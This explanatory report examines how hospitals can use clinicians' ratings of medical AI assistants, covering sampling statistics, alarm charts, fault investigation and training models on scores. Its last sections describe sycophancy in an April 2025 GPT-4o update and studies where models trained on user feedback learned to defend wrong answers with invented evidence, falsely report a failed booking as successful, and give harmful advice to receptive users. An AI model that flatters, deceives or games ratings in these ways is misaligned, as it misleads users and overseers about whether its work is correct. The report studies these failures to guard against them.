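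Having several people rate each answer helps only if the hospital combines their scores sensibly. If each of three users independently has a 40% chance of flagging an error, a majority will flag it only 35% of the time, which is worse than one user alone. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found this pattern among students looking for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individuals missed 51.1% of those cells on average, and majority votes of seven people appeared to miss even more. If one low score were enough to flag an answer, the three users would catch 78% of errors but also flag 27% of correct answers.

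### Voluntary reports of patient harm

Hospitals have long relied on staff to report harm to patients, and researchers have compared those reports with reviews of patient records. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a team in Linköping, Sweden, that reviewed 20 randomly chosen records a month for four years. The team found 271 harms in 960 records, and only 17 of those harms (6.3%) were in the hospital's voluntary reporting system.

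Staff filed 24,834 reports in those four years, including reports of near misses and other incidents. If the 960 records were typical of the hospital's 128,100 admissions, patients suffered about 36,000 harms over the same period. Comparing only these totals could wrongly suggest that the system caught most of the harms. Counting low scores in a medical assistant's log could mislead in the same way, because even a large number can come almost entirely from correct answers that users disliked.

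American hospitals captured a larger share of harms in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), but the review also counted harms found through other surveillance systems. Staff often had not considered the missed events to be harm, and hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture. For medical assistants, investigation would be a fourth step, because someone has to read a low-scored answer to find the error.

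Harm reports and ratings are not perfectly comparable. Filing a harm report takes longer than clicking a number, which should make reports rarer. But an infected wound is easier to notice than a wrong dose that looks plausible, and a hospital might expect staff to report more of the problems they can see.

### What an absence of low scores proves

Suppose none of the 160 scores in the example were low. If the true share of low scores is *p*, the chance of no low scores among *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. *Missing data as data* calls this the rule of three and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 160 scores, the limit is 1.9%.

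That 1.9% is an upper limit on the rate of low scores among answers like the ones users rated. The limit on errors is higher if users miss some of them. If users notice 40% of errors and score them low, the error rate among those answers could be as high as 4.7%. If they notice 10%, it could be as high as 19%, and if they notice none, the scores set no limit. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

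A vendor could make the figure look much better by using all 10,000 answers as *n*. Dividing 3 by 10,000 gives 0.03%, but that treats the 9,840 unrated answers as if users had approved them. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents say they haven't been burgled, burglary is rare there, but the same reply from only 10% of residents is little evidence about everyone else. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises drug companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from the rate of voluntary reports. It recommends applying the rule of three to the number of patients studied.

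Having no low scores can be a bad sign. In the example, users would normally give low scores to about 11% of the answers they rate, so the chance of no low scores in 160 ratings is about 1 in 100 million. The hospital should first check that the rating control still works.

### Comparing two versions of a tool

Hospitals often want to know whether a new version of an assistant scores higher than the old one. The usual formula for the number of scores needed is:

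**scores for each version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / *d*²**

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores and *d* is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* if it exists (the power). With a standard deviation of 2 and a difference of 0.3 points, each version needs about 700 scores. At a rating rate of 1.6%, that takes about 44,000 answers per version. The log that Unell and colleagues studied gained about 37 ratings a week, so collecting 1,400 scores for the two versions would take about 37 weeks, and the vendor might well have replaced both by then.

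The formula also assumes that the scores are independent, which they are not if a few people leave most of them. Suppose each user sees only one version and leaves ten scores, and any two scores from the same user have a correlation of 0.2. The hospital would then need 2.8 times as many scores, or almost 2,000 per version.

Errors lower the mean score so little that a much safer version might not score noticeably higher. Suppose users give an answer an 8, or a 2 if they notice an error. If 3% of answers contain errors and users notice 40% of them, errors lower the mean by 0.03 × 0.4 × 6, or about 0.07 points, so a version that made no errors would gain only that much. Detecting that gain would take about 12,000 scores per version, or roughly 750,000 answers. Comparing the share of low scores instead would take about 18,000 scores per version.

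### When a run of low scores should trigger a review

Alarm thresholds are for cases where there is no clear report of harm, but low scores become more frequent and nobody knows whether that is chance. Hospitals already use control charts for this. *The I′-chart* explains that these charts separate the ordinary fluctuations of a stable process from a change with a specific cause. An assistant that gets 3% of its answers wrong every week is stable, even if 3% is far too high. A broken document index that stops the assistant from finding recent test results is a specific cause.

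Suppose users leave 40 scores a week and the hospital starts a review whenever 10 or more are low. Under the assumptions of the 10,000-answer example, about 4 scores would be low in a normal week. Now suppose the index breaks and spoils 40% of answers, and users give low scores to 60% of the spoiled answers they rate, because missing results are easy to notice.

| Situation | Scores that are low | Chance of an alarm that week |
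|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 10.9% | 0.9% |
| Error rate doubles from 3% to 6% | 11.8% | 1.6% |
| Document index breaks | 30.5% | 82% |

The alarm would probably catch the broken index within a week, but it would almost never catch the doubled error rate, which would add about 75 wrong answers a week. False alarms would occur about once every two years. If the 3% error rate had been there since the tool's launch, no alarm would catch it, because the baseline would already include those errors.

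*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes the use of CUSUM charts for clinical outcomes. A CUSUM chart is better at detecting small changes because it adds up results over time. In its simplest form, it keeps a running total of observed events minus expected ones. With the doubled error rate, the total would rise by about 19 low scores in a year, but chance alone would typically move it by about 14 in either direction. The broken index would add almost 8 low scores in its first week.

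In *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) set their CUSUM charts to a chosen probability of false alarm. They warn that results depend on a hospital's volume of cases and its normal failure rate, so a threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. The same is true of departments. A separate chart for each department could reveal a fault that affects only cardiology, but each chart would have fewer scores. Together, twenty charts with the false-alarm rate in the table would produce a false alarm about every five weeks.

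Rare events such as harm reports are easier to track by counting the answers between them. Walberg and Brustad, in *Abstracts from the 5th International Conference on Prevention & Infection Control*, describe a Norwegian hospital trust that uses a display called a g chart to track the number of operations between serious infections. If an assistant normally receives one harm report per 5,000 answers, a second report within 100 answers of the first would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

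Software companies have found sudden faults through user feedback. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding assistant worse for some users in spring 2026. One introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's record of its earlier reasoning. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and the company's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users described. Anthropic says users' reports helped it find and fix the faults, but it had at first struggled to distinguish those reports from normal variation in feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline.

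Something similar had happened in 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that apparently normal variation turned out to be three separate bugs. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Programmers may be better placed than clinicians to notice and report such a decline, since they can run the code and see it fail.

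Clinicians report faults they can't overlook. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, the most common theme in the 107 feedback entries was the assistant's failure to generate commands properly (39.3%).

An alarm doesn't identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several possible causes, including a model update, a change in the documents the tool searches, and a new group of users. It suggests that an alarm could trigger an audit, human review, a switch to a fallback, or the suspension of one feature. A hospital should decide in advance who can suspend a feature, because an index fault on a Friday evening could affect hundreds of answers by Monday.

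### What happens as errors become rarer

As models improve, low scores become a less efficient way to find the remaining errors. If the error rate in the example fell from 3% to 0.3% and nothing else changed, 10,000 answers would contain 30 errors. Users would flag about one error per 52,000 answers, but would still give low scores to about 16 correct answers per 10,000. The positive predictive value would therefore fall from 11% to about 1.2%. A reviewer would have to read 84 low-scoring answers to find one error, and might reasonably stop reading them. Users may also complain less about the length or style of better models' correct answers, which would raise the positive predictive value, but they may come to expect more.

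Users may also notice a smaller share of the errors, because people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer. Epping and colleagues call this the prevalence effect. Their student volunteers knew how common the cancerous cells were and had no other work to do, so the 51.1% miss rate can't be applied directly to clinicians. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a similar problem in clinical work. People are least likely to catch errors when a system has usually been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is ending. The survey in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* found that clinicians with more trust in AI drafting tools checked the text less completely, while those who had seen errors checked it more.

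Seeing an error may make people more alert to the next one only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. These samples are small, but a clinician using a very good assistant might see hundreds of correct answers between two errors. If the share of errors that users notice and score low also fell by half, to 20%, they would flag one error in about every 104,000 answers.

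## Investigating low scores and repairing the tool

Low scores catch few individual errors but are better at revealing a fault that spoils many answers. In the example with 10,000 answers, the chance that a user rates a wrong answer and scores it low is 0.64% (1.6% × 40%). If one fault spoils *k* answers, the chance that at least one of them gets a low score is 1 − (1 − 0.0064)ᵏ, assuming users rate independently. This chance is 6% for a fault that spoils 10 answers, 47% for 100 and 85% for 300. The hospital benefits only if someone traces the low score to the fault and finds the other answers it spoiled.

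The work has seven steps:

1. Recover everything the software logged while producing the answer.
2. Have a clinician judge the answer without seeing its score.
3. Find the cause.
4. Fix it.
5. Search the unrated answers for the same fault.
6. Retest the tool on old and fresh questions.
7. Tell the person who left the score what the team did.

When a report of possible harm arrives, someone has to contact the patient's clinicians first. The report then goes through the same steps as any other, whatever its score. In the invented case, the pharmacist rated the answer with the wrong dose an 8 and pressed the harm button, so a team that investigated only low scores would have ignored the report.

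### Reconstructing and judging the answer

The finished answer rarely shows which step caused an error. Before AskTrip's launch in June 2025, a tester asked Trip Database why an answer had left out a recent systematic review from a Lancet journal. The team first blamed a missing synonym, because the question said "ablation" and the review's abstract said "ablative", but adding the synonym changed nothing. The team then built a test page that displayed every stage of the process, and saw that the language model was checking only about two thirds of the search results for relevance and had never checked the review. The page also showed that when more than ten articles were relevant, the model chose among them at random, a fault the tester had not reported.

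AskTrip now shows users a similar record for each answer. In an example from Jon Brassey of Trip Database, searches for a question about a water-jet treatment for an enlarged prostate returned 292 results, or 202 without duplicates. The software prioritised 26 documents, extracted evidence from 10 and cited 8. If an important trial is missing from an answer, an investigator can find the step where it dropped out.

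The log should also include questions that the assistant refused, since a refusal leaves no answer to score. In a review of about fifty refused questions, Trip Database (2026) found that the filter was mainly stopping badly worded questions, not unsafe ones.

The clinician who judges the answer should see the question and the patient's record, but not the score or comment. The team should mix in some answers that nobody complained about, because a reviewer who knows every answer drew a complaint will expect to find faults. After recording a verdict, the reviewer can read the comment and judge again. The comment may mention something missing from the record, and keeping both verdicts shows how often comments change the reviewer's mind.

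One reviewer may not be enough for a serious case. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a model trained largely on human medical writing may have learned the mental shortcuts that mislead clinicians. A reviewer who relies on memory could then make the same mistake as the tool, so the reviewer should look up the dose.

Reviewers cannot settle every case by looking up the answer, because reputable sources sometimes disagree. Trip Database's *Quality control in action* (2025) describes an answer that recommended preventive antibiotics for patients with cirrhosis and bleeding in the upper gut. The answer matched current guidelines, but a new systematic review cast doubt on whether the antibiotics reduce deaths. A hospital has to decide in advance which source its reviewers should follow in such cases.

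### Finding the cause

The same visible error can have several causes, so *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) separates the reason a system failed from the form the failure took. Its reviewers recorded 178 failures in 148 patients. A clinician then graded the harm each failure would probably cause if someone followed the recommendation without checking it. Grading harm this way is a sensible way to decide what to fix first.

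| What the investigation finds | Cause | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model received the right text but contradicted it | False statement | Change the prompt or model, or add a check |
| The model received the right text but left it out | Omission | Specify what this kind of answer must include |
| The model never received the right text | Retrieval failure | Repair the index, search terms or document limits |
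| The question has more than one meaning | Unclear question | Have the tool ask, or state which meaning it chose |
| The content is right but too long, too short or hard to use | Style | Change the format or let users choose |

Suppose the log in the invented case shows that the software cuts off each guideline after its first few pages. The doses for patients with kidney failure come later, so the model never received them. The pharmacist saw a wrong number because retrieval had failed, and telling the model to be careful with doses would not have fixed that.

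AskTrip had a similar problem when it gave a poor answer about vitamin B12 injections for pernicious anaemia, because the relevant British guideline uses the term "autoimmune gastritis". The team repaired the search by making it treat the two terms as equivalent. AskTrip's 20,000th question had a different problem, which was that it was ambiguous. The user asked for the differential diagnoses for achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, in children with chronic constipation. That could mean conditions that resemble achondroplasia, causes of constipation in children generally, or causes of constipation in children with achondroplasia. A tool that blends the three may write a fluent answer that fits none of them.

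Some complaints do not lead to a repair. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* lists 19 outcomes of investigations into Hyperscribe, a tool that turns recorded consultations into chart entries. Six were fixes, seven explanations to the user, four requests for customised settings and two requests for new features. An explanation is the right response when the tool works as designed and the user expected something else. It also takes the vendor the least work, so a hospital should have its own clinician confirm that the user was mistaken.

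### Searching, retesting and replying

Once the team knows the cause, it can search the log for other answers that the fault may have affected, whatever their scores. In the invented case, it would pull every answer about a drug dose for which the software had cut off a guideline. If that search returned 240 answers and a pharmacist found 30 wrong doses among them, the team would have found 30 errors by following up one harm report. The hospital would then have to contact the clinicians who received those answers. Trip Database did something similar for broken links. Users could already report the ones they happened to find, but the company built a program to check links across its database.

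Simple searches miss many faults. A language model can check thousands of answers for a particular kind of omission, but it may apply a different standard from a clinician's. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) examined cases in which a model rated a medical chatbot's answer incomplete and a clinician rated it complete. In roughly 80% of them, the model's objections were unrelated to any observation the clinician had made. The model can shortlist answers, but a clinician should decide which of them are wrong.

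The team should begin retesting by asking the failed question several times. Trip Database (2025) acknowledges that AskTrip can give slightly different answers and references when someone repeats a question. If the old version gave the wrong dose in 30% of runs, it would pass a single test 70% of the time without any repair, but it would pass ten in a row only about 3% of the time.

The team also needs old questions that the tool used to answer well, in case the repair broke something, and new ones that nobody looked at while designing the repair. Hyperscribe's developers ran each new version on the same 823 cases, which cost about $3,600 per version. Clinicians had already spent 919 hours writing scoring criteria for those cases. Changes to the prompts and data format, the kinds of change made in response to user complaints, left the median score at 83% to 84%. Newer underlying models raised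 it to about 95%.

The repairs may have worked even though the median stayed flat. Only 8 of the 107 feedback entries concerned statements attributed to the wrong speaker, and a repair to such an uncommon fault could work perfectly without changing the median of 823 cases. Each repair therefore needs test cases that contain the fault it is meant to fix. Users also complained that they could not stop a paused recording without resuming it first, a problem that no set of written cases would have revealed.

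The reply to the rater should say what the reviewer concluded, what the team changed and, if the answer was wrong, what it should have said. Trip Database replies publicly on its blog. In one case, a clinician and a medical student saw a green box labelled "Good" beside a cautious answer about radiotherapy for osteoarthritis. They took the colour as support for the treatment, but it referred to confidence in the answer. A little over a week after Trip Database described the complaint, its *User feedback on the AskTrip Answer Score* (2026) announced that the company had removed the colours and now rated the evidence and the answer separately.

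### The AskTrip redesign

AskTrip's low ratings contributed to a much larger redesign, although all the information about that redesign comes from the developer. In *Moving fast*, Brassey (2025) introduced a feedback form beneath every question. By February 2026, users had left hundreds of ratings, about 15% of them low. Trip Database doesn't describe the form's scale in words. Brassey mentions an answer that a user rated as poor, so the scale may have verbal labels. The 15% therefore cannot be converted into a cut-off on a 0-to-10 scale.

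Users complained about answers that drifted from the question and about confident answers based on thin evidence. Trip Database calls the second kind "EBM wallpaper", after evidence-based medicine. About a third of users wanted more detail, but jrbtrip's review of the year attributes that figure to a user survey, so it does not describe the people who left low ratings.

One complaint shows what a comment can add to a low score. jrbtrip reports that the researcher Luis Carlos Saiz gave a poor rating to an answer about knee osteoarthritis. The answer relied on systematic reviews that included a misleading trial, whose published main outcome differed from the one registered before the trial began. Saiz had led a reanalysis using the registered outcome, and the treatment's apparent advantage disappeared. A general reviewer would probably have approved the answer because it cited four systematic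 reviews. Brassey planned to add warnings about such trials to AskTrip's data but gave no date.

The other user received an answer with only three references and sent Brassey papers the answer had missed. AskTrip's backup search for questions with too little evidence had not run because six papers had looked relevant at an earlier stage. Brassey decided to search PubMed, a large index of medical papers, from the start and keep the results in reserve. The team evidently made this change, since the record for the water-jet question lists 53 PubMed results in reserve.

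Trip Database's *AskTrip turns one today* (2026) announced the redesign, with reworked prompts, three searches instead of one and longer answers. In a ten-question test before the release, the two new searches found six references that the old one had missed. This small test measured retrieval directly, but not whether the answers were more accurate.

Trip Database does not appear to have published any measure of accuracy from both before and after the redesign. The closest baseline is in its *What scaling taught us about AskTrip* (2025), which reports that staff read every answer and found 13 clear failures in about 1,500. They guessed that a similar number of other answers were not good enough, which would bring the total to 1.7%. Staff also logged problems in this period, including invented citations and an animal study not labelled as one. The reviewers worked for the developer and published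 no criteria, but they read even the answers that nobody had complained about.

The later 15% rate of low ratings is about nine times as high as 1.7%. The two figures come from different periods, and unhappy users may be more likely to leave ratings, but many of the low ratings were probably for answers that the staff would have passed. A small retest can also mislead, because at the staff review's rate of 13 failures in 1,500, a test of 250 questions has an 11% chance of finding no failures.

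### What comments and corrections add

A pilot of a tool that summarises hospital inpatients' charts shows how clinicians' comments can guide repairs. Between July and September 2025, 26 clinicians generated 783 summaries. They gave structured feedback on 172 and marked 107 of those (62%) as helpful and free of errors. They also commented on 124 summaries. The team used a language model to split the comments into 331 segments and label each by topic and as positive or negative. Physicians reviewed the labels as the team refined its instructions to the model.

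The comments about overall usefulness added little to the ratings, because 24 of 37 labels (65%) were positive. The comments on particular tasks and features were more informative:

| Subject of the comments | Negative labels |
|---|---|
| Laboratory summaries | 21 of 26 |
| Dates | 6 of 6 |

Nobody could tell from the 62% that laboratory summaries needed attention first. But the 21 negative labels don't show that 21 summaries were wrong. One clinician could have given several of them, and a complaint about layout counts the same as one about a false potassium value. Someone still has to read the comments and check the charts to find out which summaries were wrong.

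A correction usually carries more information than a score. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A 0-to-10 score can carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. If 90% of scores are 10 and the rest are 9, a score carries only 0.47 bits on average. A pharmacist who corrects a dose might pick out one wrong sentence from 20 and one right dose from eight plausible ones. If all 160 combinations were equally likely, the correction would carry about 7.3 bits. The team can also use the correction to ask the question again and check for the right dose, which a score of 2 alone wouldn't let them do.

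CataractBot, an older tool for patients having cataract surgery in Bangalore, collected corrections systematically. In *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) followed 318 patients and attendants for 24 weeks. The bot answered at once, marked its answer as unverified, and asked a doctor or patient coordinator whether it was "accurate and complete". An expert who chose "No" wrote a correction, which the bot combined with its first answer and sent to the patient. A senior surgeon chose which corrections to add to the bot's knowledge base and edited about half of those first.

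Five doctors and two coordinators verified 91.71% of the answers. They marked 65.60% accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.62% in the last four. Because they judged nearly every answer, this increase is better evidence of improvement than a rise in optional scores. It is not conclusive, because the reviewers were not blinded and later patients may have asked easier questions.

The corrections also created a new problem because doctors disagreed. One approved advice that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions entered the knowledge base, and the bot began to answer "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days". A hospital that collects corrections needs someone with the authority to settle such disagreements before they affect the tool's answers.

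Experts also left 25% of logistical answers unverified, compared with 1% of medical ones. Many logistical questions concerned one patient's schedule, so correcting those answers would not have reduced the experts' future workload. Verification took 160 minutes on average, which may suit a patient preparing for surgery but not a doctor about to prescribe. A practical version for a clinicians' assistant would invite anyone who reports an error to suggest a correction and have a second person confirm it.

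### False signs of improvement

The most vocal users can mislead a team. At the hospital system that Dai and colleagues studied, one physician wrote about a third of the comments, so a list of the most common complaints would partly have reflected that physician's preferences. By contrast, *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google* (2026) reports 517 pieces of feedback from 437 developers on a tool that explains failed software tests. Counting how many people raised a problem, as well as how many times they raised it, shows whether the complaint is widespread or comes from a few frequent commenters.

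Repairs can also help some users while making the tool worse for others. In February, Trip Database planned short answers that users could expand. It made answers longer in its June release, citing the third of users who had found them too short. That may have been the right choice, but longer answers take more time to check, and users who were content with short ones had less reason to write in.

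The average rating can rise because the mix of questions changed. According to jrbtrip, the share of AskTrip questions that were non-clinical, on matters such as staffing, training and ethics, rose from 6–7% in the first months to 13–14% in early 2026. If non-clinical questions scored 3 points higher than clinical ones (an invented figure), that shift alone would raise the average by about 0.2 points. The mix can also change suddenly. In May 2026, three runs of closely related questions, possibly from a training event, made up 200 of the month's 530 non-clinical questions. An analyst can compare scores within each type of question, or reweight the new scores to match the old mix.

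The mix of users can change at the same time as the tool. On the day AskTrip announced its redesign, it also lifted its restrictions for free users until the end of July to mark its first anniversary. Any change in ratings that summer could reflect the new answers, the new users or both.

Chance can also make a repair look successful, through an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose an assistant's scores average 7.5 with a standard deviation of 2, and users leave 40 scores a week. The weekly average will vary by about 0.3 points (2/√40) even if nothing changes. If the team changes the prompt whenever the average falls below 7, chance alone will trigger a change about three times a year. Scores in those weeks will average about 6.9, and the following week's will average 7.5 even if the new prompt does nothing.

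The team should therefore compare scores from the weeks after a repair with the long-run average, not with the bad week that prompted it. If the fault is not dangerous, a better test is to give the new version to a random half of users while the rest keep the old one. Regression to the mean and changes in the questions would then affect both groups alike. The comparison still needs hundreds of scores, and it measures satisfaction rather than accuracy.

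A team can investigate and resolve every low-scoring answer and still miss most of the errors. In the example with 10,000 answers, about 5 of the 160 scored answers are wrong, and about 3 of those 5 have a score above the cut-off. A reviewer would find one error in about every 9 low-scoring answers and one in about every 50 high-scoring ones. Reading high-scoring answers at random is therefore slow, but the team can start with those on subjects where it has already found a fault. In the invented case, those would be the answers about doses for patients with kidney failure, including the one that the doctor rated 9.

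## Training and routing models on scores

A team repairing a fault reads each complaint and decides whether it is justified, but training uses all the scores without that check. It adjusts the model to write more answers like the ones users rated highly, including the wrong anticoagulant dose that the doctor rated 9. A milder use of scores leaves the assistant unchanged and trains a second program to predict which questions will lead to low-rated answers, so that the hospital can route those questions to an extra check or decline to answer them.

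None of the hospital deployments discussed so far documents training its assistant on clinicians' scores. *WundtGPT* (2024), the nearest health example, describes a chatbot that acts as a psychologist. Its developers trained it on answers labelled good or bad, but the labels came from a classification of how empathetic each answer was. The evidence on training with people's ratings therefore comes from general chatbots, shopping advice and programming.

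### Turning scores into training data

Developers can use scores as numbers, labels or pairs. They can train a reward model to predict the numerical score from a question and its answer. They can turn scores into labels by setting cut-offs, for example calling an answer good at 8 or above and bad at 5 or below, and discarding the answers in between. They can also pair two answers to the same question and record which one scored higher.

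Training on ratings usually uses pairs of answers to the same question, judged by the same person, because a hard question or a harsh rater then affects both answers equally. Hospital logs seldom contain such pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that users usually give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single response, with no second response to compare. Pairing one doctor's 9 with another doctor's 4 would not help, since the doctors may score differently.

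A reward model can still be trained on single answers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, took a public set of paired answers, randomly discarded one answer from each pair and labelled the others good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer in new pairs than one trained on full pairs. With more than 100,000 examples, the gap became marginal. However, the labels came from people who had compared two answers, whereas a clinician who clicks thumbs up or down has usually seen only one.

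Some methods do without a reward model and adjust the assistant directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which *KTO* (2024) introduced, accepts unpaired good and bad labels. It compares how likely the model is to write an answer now with how likely it was before training. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

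**loss for a good answer = λ_D × (1 − σ(*b* × (*h* − *z*)))**

**loss for a bad answer = λ_U × (1 − σ(*b* × (*z* − *h*)))**

- *h* is the logarithm of the answer's probability now divided by its probability before training.
- *z* is a reference point that measures how far the model has drifted overall.
- σ here is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- *b* sets how sharply the loss responds, and λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad answers count.

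If *z* is 0 and the other constants are 1, a good answer has a loss of 0.5 before training. The loss falls to 0.33 when the model becomes twice as likely to write the answer, and to 0.2 when it becomes four times as likely. Each further doubling lowers the loss by less, so the example has less and less effect on training. For a bad answer, the loss falls in the same way as the model becomes less likely to write it. The developer can raise λ_U to give complaints more weight, but no setting can identify a good label given to a wrong dose.

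### What the reward estimates

When developers use a reward model, the last step is to optimise the assistant against it. The assistant writes answers, the reward model grades them, and the training software makes the highly graded ones more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the usual objective like this:

**choose the model π that maximises E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀)**

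Here *x* is everything the assistant receives, *y* is its answer and *r* is the reward. The KL term measures how far the new model π has moved from the original, π₀, and keeps it from changing too much. A larger β puts more weight on reward.

If the reward model learns from optional scores, it estimates:

***r*(*x*, *y*) ≈ E[score | *x*, *y*, someone chose to rate]**

This is the expected score among people who rate such an answer. Because of non-response bias, it can differ from the average score that all users would have given. It also contains no term for whether the answer is right.

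Treating missing ratings as bad ones also changes what a model estimates. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples from Meta's general chatbot, where users can attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a response. About 0.1% of responses receive one. They labelled every response without a heart 0, so the model predicts the chance that a user both likes an answer and clicks the heart. In a hospital log where 98% of entries are blank, labelling the blanks 0 would partly teach a model which users tend to leave ratings.

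### A toy case with two styles

Suppose an assistant can answer in a cautious style or a confident one. Cautious answers are wrong 2% of the time and confident ones 10% of the time. Users notice one error in five and give those answers a 2. Otherwise, they give cautious answers a 7 and confident ones a 9.

- **Cautious:** raters notice an error in 0.4% of answers, so the average is 0.996 × 7 + 0.004 × 2 = 6.98.
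- **Confident:** raters notice an error in 2% of answers, so the average is 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 2 = 8.86.

Training on the average score favors the confident style, which has five times the errors. It would still do so if users who noticed an error were ten times as likely to leave a score, because the confident style would average 7.8 and the other style 6.8. Even if raters caught every error, the averages would be 8.3 and 6.9. To make them equal, those raters would have to give each wrong answer about −15.5, which a scale with a minimum of 0 doesn't allow.

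The choice of label matters more than one might expect:

| Training label | Cautious | Confident | Style that training prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6.98 | 8.86 | Confident |
| Share of answers scoring 8 or more | 0% | 98% | Confident |
| Share of pairs won, if one user scores both | 2% | 98% | Confident |
| Share of answers scoring above 5 | 99.6% | 98% | Cautious, barely |

A cut-off of 8 makes every cautious answer a bad example, whether or not it is correct. With a cut-off of 5, the difference in style has no effect, and the only bad examples are errors that somebody noticed. The lower cut-off is safer, but the remaining difference is only 1.6 percentage points, and it would disappear if more than a few users gave cautious answers a 4 for being vague.

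The objective also shows how far training would go. Its exact solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β*r*). Suppose the assistant starts with equal shares of the two styles, and the reward model gives every answer the average score for its style:

| Pressure (β) | Confident answers | Average score | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 7.9 | 6.0% |
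| 0.5 | 72% | 8.3 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 87% | 8.6 | 8.9% |
| 2 | 98% | 8.8 | 9.8% |

A dashboard of scores would record steady improvement.

The table is based on the assumption that the reward model can recognise style but not errors. In the starting mix, wrong answers score lower on average than right ones (7.3 against 8.0) because raters catch some of them. With a reward model that could identify each wrong answer, this difference would lower the error rate to about 2.4% at a pressure of 1. But the model would have to learn to identify wrong answers from a log in which four out of five of them are rated 7 or 9. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and considered it useful only for tone or style.

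Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of the toy result. Weak training pressure makes a trait more common whenever answers with the trait earn more reward, on average, than answers without it. In the toy case, the trait is confidence, and errors increase because they are more common in confident answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings contributing to a bad release involves a general chatbot. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, which means it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version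 the next day, which took about 24 hours.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and the company thinks it probably amplified the shift. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and does not say how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company gave a simpler explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

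The checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on fixed sets of questions, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but such trials track thumbs ratings, among other things, so this one partly measured the same ratings that training had just pushed up. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

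The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testing by hand. It also said it would block a release over problems such as hallucination, deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good. A hospital could adopt that last rule without training a model. If users rate a vendor's new version higher but a pharmacist finds its dosing answers slightly off, the hospital should delay the update.

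### Models that learn to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, now old, to win approval for its answers to questions about long passages. One of their reward models was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers to their own questions. After training, human evaluators with three minutes per question approved 9.4 percentage points more answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The evaluators approved 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The model had learned to defend wrong choices with selective or invented evidence, which also makes wrong medical answers hard to reject.

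In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly used KTO to train a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed and the user could not see the error message. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the failure earned thumbs-downs. In another, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, and the model learned to give it to them while treating the others normally, a pattern that averages would hide. Adding safety training or filtering the data with an LLM judge only partly helped, and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

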